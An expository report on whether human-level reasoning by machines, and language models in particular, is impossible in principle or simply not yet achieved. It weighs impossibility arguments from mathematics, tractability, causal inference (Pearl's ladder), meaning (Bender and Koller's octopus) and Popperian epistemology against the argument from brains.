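# Is human-level machine reasoning impossible, or only not yet achieved? What language models can and cannot show

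## What the question asks and how evidence bears on it

The question of whether a machine could reason as well as a person is as old as computer science. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) traces it to Alan Turing's papers of the 1940s and 1950, and to a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In that proposal, two mathematicians and two electrical engineers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have disputed the conjecture ever since. In recent years the dispute has mostly concerned language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems.

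People who deny that machines can reason at a human level usually say that "machines cannot reason like us". This claim is ambiguous in two ways, so two people can argue about it while agreeing on all the facts. "Cannot" could mean anything from logically impossible to not yet engineered. "Like us" could mean as well as people do or in the same way.

In this report, human-level reasoning means drawing conclusions, solving new problems and explaining things as well as a competent person does. That standard is well below perfection, which matters for some of the arguments.

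### Five meanings of "cannot"

The strongest version of the impossibility claim is that logic or mathematics rules out human-level reasoning in every machine, whatever its design. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence) is "for mathematical reasons impossible". Their argument covers only what can run on a computer, but few people in this debate have any other kind of machine in mind. The model for such a result is the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Faster chips and better programmers cannot change this. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is beyond computation, and that no proposed proof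 has been generally accepted, as the halting result has.

A different version puts the barrier in physics. On this view, logic permits the machine, but nobody can build it from real matter and energy. Tim Dettmers comes closest to holding it in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 blog post that argues from "the physical reality of computation". In a podcast discussion, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he based the case on diminishing returns, the resources needed to move data in and out of memory, and the claim that graphics processors (the chips that train and run these models) will not improve meaningfully. Dan Fu, who took the other side, answered that engineers can still make fuller use of the chips they have. Dettmers's limits are mostly limits on hardware that engineers know how to make, so "physics forbids it" somewhat overstates his position. Both readings so far, the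 mathematical and the physical, amount to *impossible in principle*.

Other problems have a solution that no computer will ever have time to find, and computer scientists call these intractable. Rapaport's example is chess. A diagram of every possible game of tic-tac-toe fits on one sheet of paper, and anyone can read off perfect play from it. The same kind of diagram exists in theory for chess, but it would take more space and time than the universe contains. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They base this claim on a proof they call the Ingenia theorem. Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*.

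Chess also shows how to get around an intractability result. Programs play superb chess without playing perfect chess, because they solve an easier neighbouring problem: find a good move, rather than the best one. People do not reason perfectly either. So a proof that perfect reasoning is intractable would leave human-level reasoning untouched, and a proof that is to bear on the question has to cover performance that is merely good enough. (The Ingenia theorem does aim at approximate performance.)

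A narrower claim is that *this method* cannot produce human-level reasoning, though another might. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) write of machine minds in general that "That day may come", but that it "cannot" come if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field. They are often read more broadly, as saying that machines will never think.

The weakest claim is that nobody has yet achieved human-level machine reasoning. Rapaport held this view in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Programs of the time had managed some part of almost every mental skill, but a program that could do one usually could not do the others. He concluded that AI had partially succeeded, and he knew of no logical or mathematical reason why it should not fully succeed. Such a claim can be true one year and false the next, so a list of what the systems of 2022 got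 wrong is poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

If mathematics rules out human-level reasoning in every machine, then language models will fall short of it and nobody has achieved it so far. But both of those claims could be true even if mathematics does not rule it out.

### As well as people, or in the same way as people

A child multiplies 17 by 23 on paper, column by column, and gets 391. A pocket calculator gets the same answer by operating on binary digits. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, treats behaviour as a function *f* from inputs to outputs and distinguishes simulating it from emulating it. One agent *simulates* another's *f*-behaviour if it also computes *f*, by any method. It *emulates* that behaviour if it computes *f* in the same way, with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same internal data structures. The calculator simulates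 the child's multiplication but does not emulate it. The two are ends of a spectrum, since a machine may share only some of a person's steps.

Human-level reasoning, as defined above, is at the simulation end because it is a claim about performance. Rapaport adds that emulation would be an odd target because there is no generic human brain to copy. People's abilities vary, and a machine's only have to fall within the human range. He also separates the question of whether thinking is computable from the question of whether brains compute, since thinking could turn out to be computable even if brains do it by quite different means.

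Much of the current scepticism is about how AI works. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. One could accept that description and still expect AI to match people at every task, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without playing the way they do.

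How a reasoner reaches its answers still matters, because any test covers only a small sample of the cases it will meet, and what we expect in the rest depends on how it got the sample right. Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. He was picking up small involuntary movements of the people around him, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Nobody could have predicted that failure from his excellent score on the ordinary test alone. Evidence about process therefore bears on human-level performance indirectly, by helping to predict whether good results will hold up on untried problems. Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring this in machines and proposes adapting those that psychologists use on babies and animals.

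Consciousness is a separate question. It seems conceivable that a machine could solve every problem a person can solve and feel nothing. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?* reports that imitating human behaviour does not establish inner experience, and that nobody has a definitive test for such experience. The arguments about reasoning do not depend on whether machines can be conscious, so the rest of the discussion leaves that question aside.

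### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation at each position can use all the text before it.

Take the text "The apple fell to the". A model might return these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

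| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| ground | 0.70 |
| floor | 0.15 |
| earth | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.10 |

In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of existing text. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "ground", the penalty is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it continues with "floor", the penalty is −ln 0.15, about 1.90. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole text. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

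This objective specifies what the network should output, but not how the network should compute it. If the text is "17 × 23 =", the penalty is smallest for a model that puts nearly all its probability on 391. A model can store the answers to problems that appear often in the training text, but for problems that never appear, it can keep the penalty low only through an internal procedure that amounts to multiplication or a decent approximation to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether training finds such procedures, because the answer can't be inferred from the phrase "next-token prediction".

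Developers then train most models further with rewards. The model writes a complete answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In mathematics and programming, the program can check whether the answer is right or the code runs. The model no longer has to match the next word of an existing document, so it can get the highest score for an answer nobody has written before.

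A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained by reward to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a result worked out in line three is available in line ten. Guerzhoy points out that people often carry out algorithms with pen and paper because human working memory is limited, and that a learner's task may get easier when the data include those written steps.

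Finally, a model is often tested inside software called a harness, which may give it memory and let it use tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the harness carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. Using tools doesn't invalidate the score, since a mathematician with a computer is still doing mathematics, but the score is then evidence about the model and harness together rather than the model alone.

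### What "statistical pattern matching" covers

Chomsky and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a "statistical engine for pattern matching", and versions of the phrase appear throughout the debate. The description fits the first stage of training well, because that stage adjusts a function until its probabilities match the patterns of a body of text.

The phrase "statistical pattern matching" fits the rest less well. Training by reward is still statistical in the sense that it adjusts probabilities based on samples, but it matches a standard of success, which can be correctness. The phrase also leaves out the chain of thought as working space, the use of tools, and what the trained network does internally when it handles a new input. Stretching the phrase to cover all of this would make it apply to anything that learns from experience, and it would no longer be obvious that it describes a defect.

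Learners differ in their *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern they favour when the data leave several open. Given 2, 4, 8, one learner might continue with 16 because it favours doubling, and another with 14 because it favours steps that grow by two. Both rules fit the data. Every learner needs some such preference, since any finite set of examples is compatible with endlessly many rules.

Guerzhoy explains this mathematically using the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem. For any particular computable function, however, there is a model that does well. A method's success therefore depends on how well its bias fits the structure of the problem. His example is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. It applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, so whatever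 it learns about an ear in the top left corner also applies in the bottom right. The structure of natural images suits this assumption, and researchers believe that this is why such networks are easy to train on photographs.

The claim that a transformer trained on text, and then by reward, cannot reach human-level reasoning is therefore best understood as a claim that its bias favours the wrong kinds of pattern. That could be true, but calling the method "statistical" does not show whether it is. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find the biases that would suit human-level intelligence, but adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved the search hopeless.

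### What a success or a failure can show

One machine that reasoned at human level, under proper checks, would refute the claim that no machine can, however many others had failed. It would also refute the claim that language models cannot, but only if it was a language model itself. A single success would not refute the claim that human-level reasoning is intractable, because that claim concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and one success is compatible with any rate of growth. But if the machine succeeded on problems of the size people actually face, at a price somebody can pay, the growth rate would be irrelevant to the question.

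Failures do not work like this. Rapaport lays out the argument from failure in steps: a machine would have to do certain very difficult things, none of the known methods can do them, and therefore they cannot be done. He says the conclusion does not follow, because it moves from "is not" to "cannot". The argument needs the extra premise that no other methods exist. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued in the same way that planetary motion was beyond understanding, given the mathematics they had. In AI the usual example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed in 1965 that computers would not be able to play chess well.

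Impossibility claims can succeed, though, as the case against perpetual motion shows. Landgrebe and Smith make this comparison themselves, according to *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account by the Swiss university USI of a seminar they gave. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because the laws of thermodynamics rule out all of them, including designs nobody has thought of, and not because many have failed. The first law excludes machines that create energy from nothing, and the second excludes machines that run in a cycle and turn the heat of their surroundings entirely into work. Rapaport accepts this standard but denies that AI's critics have met it, because there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, while the two sides still dispute whether there are any against machine intelligence.

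Most real evidence is neither a full success nor a proof. A model solves some problems of a kind and fails at others, and the right response is to change one's confidence by some amount. How much depends on how differently the rival claims predicted the result. Bayes's rule gives the arithmetic. Let *I* be the claim that human-level reasoning is impossible in principle, and *E* the evidence:

$$P(I \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(E \mid I)\,P(I) + P(E \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

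The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.20 in *I*, and a new model fails a test of the whole of human-level reasoning. If *I* is true, the probability of failure was 1.0. If *I* is false, failure was still very likely, because most attempts at hard things fail, so suppose its probability was 0.9. The new belief is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.72), or about 0.22, so the failure is evidence for *I* but raises the belief by only about two percentage points.

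Suppose instead that the model succeeds at one hard part of the task. This is compatible with *I*, which concerns the whole task, so suppose the success has a probability of 0.5 if *I* is true and 0.9 if *I* is false. The probability of *I* then falls from 0.20 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72), or about 0.12. Someone who sees both the overall failure and the partial success ends up at about 0.13, if the two results are independent given the truth or falsity of *I*. People who argue about the same model, with one side citing its successes and the other its failures, are in roughly this position.

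Ten failures by models of much the same design, trained on much the same text, are not independent evidence. If a shared defect made the first model fail, it would make the other nine fail whether or not *I* is true, and the belief in *I* would stay close to 0.22. Ten independent failures would raise it from 0.20 to about 0.42. A single failure is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that language models cannot reach human level. If they *could*, one might put the chance of this one failing at only 0.6, and a belief of 0.20 in the narrower claim would then rise to about 0.29.

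The 0.5 is the number most open to dispute. A defender of impossibility can reply that machines were always going to manage isolated parts, so the success was just as likely either way. With 0.9 on both sides, the belief in impossibility stays at 0.20, and the reply is legitimate if the defender took that view before the result came in. If a critic had instead named that very part as out of reach, and so gave the success a probability of only 0.1, the belief drops to about 0.03. Dreyfus made this second kind of prediction about chess, and it weakened his side's case somewhat when the programs started winning.

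By the same reasoning, a correct answer is weak evidence if the test question and its answer were already in the training text. Even a machine that could only recall would get it right, so the result barely distinguishes between the claims.

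## The argument that prediction from patterns cannot produce explanation

The best-known argument against language models as a route to reasoning appeared in the *New York Times* on 8 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts wrote it with Jeffrey Watumull, who directs artificial intelligence at a technology company. They mention some errors that language models make, but they argue mainly from what an explanation is. If explaining takes more than predicting, and these models only predict, then better models of the same kind will still be unable to explain anything, however well they predict.

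### The 2023 essay, step by step

Chomsky and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The mark of true intelligence is the ability to explain.
2. To explain an event, one has to say what caused it and what would have happened otherwise.
3. Machine learning programs only describe and predict.
4. These programs learn languages that no human could learn just as easily as human ones, so they cannot tell the possible from the impossible.
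5. Programs of this kind therefore cannot reach understanding.

Suppose someone holding an apple opens their hand. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. Understanding gravity helps in unfamiliar conditions, since it lets a person say something about apples on the Moon without having dropped one there. A commenter in the forum thread *Chomsky on ChatGPT link* objected that ChatGPT does give causal explanations. But apples and gravity appear in so many textbooks that a program capable only of recall would pass a test that used this example.

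The premise about languages comes from Chomsky's linguistics. In his view, children learn a grammar quickly and from little data because they are born with a "universal grammar", which restricts the languages they consider. An impossible language breaks those restrictions. For example, the position of "not" might depend on whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. On this view, people have a strong inductive bias towards human languages and the programs have none. The authors extend the point to facts, complaining that the programs can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round.

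That extension is shaky because a language that children cannot learn is impossible in a different sense from an apple that falls upwards. A program with no preference among grammars might still have learned which physical events can happen. So evidence about impossible languages bears on how well a program's bias suits language, and only loosely on whether the program can explain anything.

"The False Promise of ChatGPT" concludes only that programs like ChatGPT cannot produce explanations. It allows that other machines may one day surpass people in insight and creativity, and its account of how children learn language does not rule out building the restrictions of universal grammar into a machine.

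They also make a prediction that anyone can check. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John is too stubborn for anyone to reason with. They write that a program "may well" take it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. Because they say only "may well", one correct answer would not refute them. But consistently correct answers, including answers about altered versions of the sentence, would count against their account of how the programs work.

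### Replies to the essay

Within days, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT had read the "stubborn" sentence correctly when he tried it. He disclosed that he was on leave at OpenAI at the time. He thought it inevitable that a learner fed false data would learn false things. He agreed that ChatGPT does not learn as people do, but thought that such models had shed light on the predictive part of human language ability. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* had also criticised ChatGPT for refusing to take moral positions, and he answered that OpenAI had chosen this behaviour and used rewards to train it in.

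Aaronson's list of the essay's complaints leaves out causes and counterfactuals, so his reply does not address its central argument. A reader raised that argument in the comments, saying that Aaronson had confused a program's output with its capacities, since ChatGPT only *seems* to interpret and explain. Aaronson answered that by this standard language models only seem to write working code. The reader replied that appearances and realities diverge when conditions change, and that "the *reason* objects fall *matters*". This is a good answer, but it makes the dispute partly empirical. If a sham explanation fails under changed conditions where a real one would hold, experimenters can change the conditions to test which kind a model gives.

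Some critics of language models disliked the essay too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, defended it against Aaronson and against the linguist Emily Bender, who had called the question of an innate universal grammar beside the point. Marcus complained that she gave no argument for this, and said she agreed with Chomsky anyway that such models statistically parrot their inputs. Bender was probably right that the question is beside the point, since one can doubt that children have a universal grammar and still hold that prediction never amounts to explanation.

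### Seeing, doing and imagining

The essay does not prove that a predictor cannot acquire causal knowledge. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already come closer to proving this in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He sorts questions into three levels and holds that nobody can answer a question at one level without information from that level or a higher one.

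| Level | Activity | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

The expression *do(x)* means that somebody sets X to the value x from outside, rather than observing that X has that value. The counterfactual expression is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

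A sealed box with two lights, X and Y, shows why the levels come apart. Someone watches the box for a year without touching it. X is on half the time. When X is on, Y is on 80% of the time, and when X is off, Y is on 20% of the time. The full record comes to four numbers:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| **X on** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **X off** | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Perhaps X drives Y: X comes on at random, and Y then comes on with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Perhaps instead Y comes on at random, and X responds with the same probabilities. Either wiring produces exactly these four numbers. Now someone forces X on. If X drives Y, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. If Y drives X, forcing X does nothing to Y, and the probability stays at 0.5. A longer record would only give the same four numbers to more decimal places. (It would help to see which light came on first, but that is extra information, and a hidden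 third component could still be driving both.)

Experiments can also fail to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if things had been different. Suppose X does drive Y, and repeated trials show that Y comes on 80% of the time when someone forces X on and 20% of the time when someone forces X off. In one possible box, Y copies X on 60% of occasions, stays on regardless on 20%, and stays off regardless on 20%. In another, Y copies X on 80% of occasions and does the opposite on the other 20%. Both boxes would produce the same experimental results. But on an occasion when both lights were on, the chance that Y would still have been on if X had been off is 25% (0.2/0.8) in the first box, where Y sometimes stays on regardless, and zero in the second. The apple example requires a counterfactual statement of this kind.

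These cases are typical rather than contrived. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. More data from the same level or more computing time would not change this.

They also give an invented medical case in which observing patients who take a drug and giving the drug to everyone lead to opposite conclusions about it. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. It saves resistant patients and kills the others. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears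 to work. But only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did.

The proof has a condition that matters a great deal for language models. The gap exists for someone who has the data and no causal assumptions. Suppose an analyst also knows that the doctors decided by blood pressure and otherwise at random. Pearl gives a formula for such cases, in which Z is the blood pressure:

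$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

In the invented case, 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure, and all the patients in this group who take the drug survive. Among the other patients, about 1.6% of those who take it survive. The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, or 0.25. The analyst gets the right answer from the misleading records, without an experiment, by using one piece of causal knowledge that the survival figures do not contain.

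Pearl wrote of the machine learning of 2018 that the choice of training objective "does not matter", because a system that optimises some property of its observed data, with no reference to the world outside, stays at the level of association. He proposed equipping machines with causal models. His objection, like the one in the 2023 essay, was to a method and not to machines as such.

### Whether reading counts as watching

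A model in its first stage of training has no control over its data, so it resembles the person watching the box. But its data are text, which includes people's reports of what happened when they forced a light on. A single sentence such as "We held X on for a hundred trials and Y came on in 79 of them" makes one of the two wirings very unlikely.

Pearl accepted this point in a 2023 interview with Amstat News, a magazine for statisticians, saying that the restrictions no longer hold because text may contain information from the two higher levels. This concession does not imply that any model can reason at those levels. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, the philosophers Wu and Yu go further, arguing that GPT-4 and similar models refuted his criticism of AI. They still see value in giving machines explicit tools for causal inference.

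A more basic problem with using the hierarchy against machines is that it applies equally to people. A scientist who only watched the two lights could not work out the wiring either. People learn about causes by running experiments, bringing assumptions, or learning from others who have done so. The proof would distinguish people from language models only if people had a source of causal information that the models lack. People might have one, such as innate causal assumptions or a childhood spent physically handling objects, but the proof does not show that they do.

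### Causal parrots

One can accept all this about text and still deny that the models reason. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call the presence of causal facts in text a "loop hole" in the mathematical result, but argue that models use it only to recite those facts. In their example, a researcher can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that height makes the air colder, while a model can find the same conclusion in Wikipedia. They think the researcher who learns this from measurements understands it and a reader of the article does not.

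They conjecture that a model that answers a causal question correctly does so only because the causal fact was in its training data and reciting it reduced the training error. Proving this, they say, would require identifying the processes that put the causal facts into the training text and showing that those facts are the best answers by the training objective. They call both steps arguably infeasible, so they tested how well models answer causal questions.

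One test used 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Among three models of the time, GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100%. Luminous and OPT improved too, but mostly by giving the same answer to everything, and a program that always said "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples, though an earlier version of the study was online before it was trained, so it may have seen the questions. On a different test, about known causal relations in particular domains, GPT-4 did no better than the older models.

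Six questions used made-up causes with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", whose effects aren't described in any encyclopedia, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. A defender of the conjecture can argue that the model recited the general rule that causes chain together, and perhaps it did. But if "reciting" includes applying a general rule to things nobody has heard of, it begins to look like ordinary reasoning. The contrast with human understanding is also weaker than it seems, because most people who know that mountains are cold at the top learned why from a teacher or a book.

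### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program that has only studied records of experiments can learn more than causal facts. They asked whether it could then run new experiments and use the results.

Their simplest test used systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best action for raising a target variable. During training, the learner took no actions and only learned to imitate recordings of the expert. In every recorded system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. At test time, the learner acted for itself in systems where E depended most strongly on D. It discovered the link through its own interventions, used it, and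 earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They described a game in which the player must find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determines which object brings a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could handle games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

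These results are counterexamples to the broad claim that passive training confines a learner to association. They do not show that passive learning is as good as learning by acting. The causal systems studied were small and had no feedback loops, the recordings contained an expert's interventions, and the learner had to be able to intervene at test time. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models with some active training will generally develop more robust causal strategies.

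Most current models do get such training. Bareinboim and colleagues place learning from a fixed set of data at the level of association, but they place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards, at the level of intervention. A model rewarded for working code changes a program and receives the results. With tools, it can also run an experiment while answering a question. This gives it interventional data about whatever it can act on, which for most models means software. It learns nothing new about drugs this way unless somebody connects it to a laboratory or a simulation.

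### The training objective and the learned algorithm

Pearl's remark about objectives and the essay's statement that machine learning only describes and predicts both fail to distinguish the training objective from the procedure a network learns, which the objective does not specify. In the example of the two lights, suppose someone trains a network only to predict the next entry in a large collection of logs. Each log comes from a different box, the two wirings are equally common, and every log includes trials in which an experimenter forced X on. After "forced X on", a network that ignores the wiring does best by assigning "Y on" a probability of 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, its average penalty is about 0.65. A network that infers the wiring from earlier entries in the same log can assign 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the wiring,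 which lowers the average penalty to about 0.60. So the prediction objective favours the network that infers what causes what, although the objective contains no term for causes.

That calculation shows an incentive to learn the better procedure, but not that the network can represent it or that training would find it. In an episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers* with the causality researchers Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, one speaker recalls changing his mind after learning that transformers can represent very general computations. He reasoned that if a transformer could represent such a program, it might be learning one, and that nobody could rule this out from the design alone.

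Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, meaning under a sufficiently large set of changes in its surroundings, must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, however its developers built or trained it. This supports the essay's premise that general intelligence requires causal knowledge, but not its premise that predictors lack such knowledge, because a language model that was robust in this sense would also have a causal model. A language model without one would fail under some change in its surroundings, as Aaronson's commenter expected.

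It is less clear how much causal knowledge ordinary competence requires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that pursue many goals, but leaves open exactly what causal knowledge they need. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change the world. People are not robust to every change either, so a machine could match them with a causal model that has similar gaps.

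### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to make a related argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

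Bender and Koller distinguish *form*, the marks or sounds of a language, from *meaning*, which they take to be the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. They claim that a system trained on form alone cannot learn this relation. This too is a claim about a method, because it leaves open what a system might learn from form together with something else.

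Lampinen and colleagues read the octopus thought experiment as an argument about causal structure that exists in the world and is only latent in language. On that reading, the reply above about the two lights applies again. An octopus that had overheard only small talk would fail to help the islander, but one that had intercepted the contents of the world's libraries would have encountered many accounts of what happens when people hit animals with sticks. Many current models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so they are no longer trained on form alone.

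None of this shows that the octopus *means* anything by "bear". Reference may require contact with actual bears, in which case the word refers to nothing when used by a model that has only read about them. But if the octopus gave sound advice about every emergency, the islander would survive, and the octopus's reasoning would meet the performance standard whether or not its words referred to anything. The bear attack is relevant to reasoning because it is a prediction that the lack of meaning will eventually cause the octopus to fail.

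### Conjecture and criticism

The essay also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science seeks explanations that are powerful and highly *improbable*. A theory that makes more claims can be false in more ways. For example, "apples fall because mass bends space-time" cannot be more probable than "apples fall", because apples fall whenever the first statement is true. Chomsky and colleagues conclude that a machine that works with probabilities is designed for the wrong goal.

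This argument conflates two kinds of probability. Popper was writing about the probability that a theory is true, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to the next word. After "Einstein explained gravity by proposing that mass", the word "bends" is likely to come next, however improbable Einstein's theory was in Popper's sense. So the training objective does not penalise bold theories for being bold. It might penalise unfamiliar ones, which is a more reasonable worry, but later training by reward reduces that pressure wherever a program can check the answer.

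The physicist David Deutsch has developed Popper's view furthest in relation to machines. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people arrive at explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting them from data. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The Greeks explained winter by a goddess's yearly return to the underworld, but the story would work as well with a different goddess or a different reason for her return. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted is hard to vary, and it correctly implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the northern has winter.

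Deutsch holds that machines could in principle create explanations, because a universal computer could carry out any physical process, including whatever people do when they create them. In his view, the obstacle is philosophical, since nobody yet understands that process well enough to program it. He still gives a reason to doubt methods that treat knowledge as something to be extracted from data.

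How far that doubt applies to language models depends on what they do with their guesses. Popper judged a conjecture by whether it survives criticism, not by its origin, so a guess that comes from statistics is as legitimate as any other. A reasoning model can carry out a form of conjecture and criticism by proposing several answers, looking for errors and discarding some, and in mathematics a separate program can check the result. Deutsch's followers could answer that developers supply the standard of success, whereas scientists also invent new standards and new problems. This objection seems more serious, and routine test questions do little to settle it because the examiner has already chosen the problem.

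### Which premises experiments can test

The claim that true intelligence consists in explaining is mostly a matter of definition, and the claim that explanation requires causes and counterfactuals is about what the word "explanation" means. Experiments can refute neither, but a defender of language models can accept both. Experiments also cannot test the claim that a program without innate structure like ours can never have true intelligence, however much it learns. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) find this claim in Chomsky's position and consider it unfalsifiable. If no performance would count against it, the claim does not limit what such a program can do.

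The premise that machine learning only describes and predicts is true by definition of the first training objective. Whether it is true of trained networks is an empirical question. Researchers can train a small network on data generated by rules they know, such as the laws of planetary orbits, and test whether it has learned the rules or only a way to forecast the next position. They can also test the premise about languages by training identical networks on English and on rule-breaking versions of it and comparing how well they learn, as Wang and Ma did.

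The parrot hypothesis also has a testable consequence, though those who proposed it could not prove it directly. Models that merely recombine their training text must fail on truly new problems, as Johnson writes in a University of California article about the views of UC San Diego faculty. A clean test would use a system that someone built after a model's training data ended and never described in writing. If the model could experiment on that system and then correctly predict what would happen under conditions nobody had tried, it could not have recited the answer.

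## The argument that brains show it can be done

Chomsky, Pearl and Deutsch object to particular ways of building machines, but all three leave open the possibility that another kind of machine could reason. The usual argument that such a machine is possible starts from the human brain, which is a physical object and reasons at human level by definition. If one physical object can do that, perhaps another can.

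The argument has three versions, which people often treat as one. The simplest is only that matter can reason. A stronger version is that a computer could simulate a brain. The third is that evolution produced reasoning without anyone understanding how it works, so engineers might also find it by searching. The versions rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

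### Matter that reasons

The simplest version of the argument is that brains are physical systems and brains reason, so some physical systems reason. In support of the first premise, the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He sees no reason to make the brain an exception. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical affects what the brain does, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

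Many sceptics about AI accept both premises. John Searle, the philosopher famous for denying that programs can think, wrote that "our bodies with our brains" are machines (quoted in Rapaport).

The argument shows that neither logic nor physics prevents matter from reasoning, but it doesn't show that computers can reason. Stomachs are physical systems that digest food, but it doesn't follow that computers can digest food. To show that computers can reason, the argument also needs the premise that they can do whatever brains do when they reason.

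Chalmers points out that a human-level machine would not have to be a computer in the ordinary sense. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that brains rely on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. Such a device would refute the claim that no machine of any kind can reason at human level, but most people in this debate are asking about computers.

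### A computer that simulates a brain

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed accounts of what can be calculated by following rules. In Turing's version, a very simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that a person could do mechanically. This claim is about mathematical procedures and does not imply that a storm or a brain carries out such a procedure.

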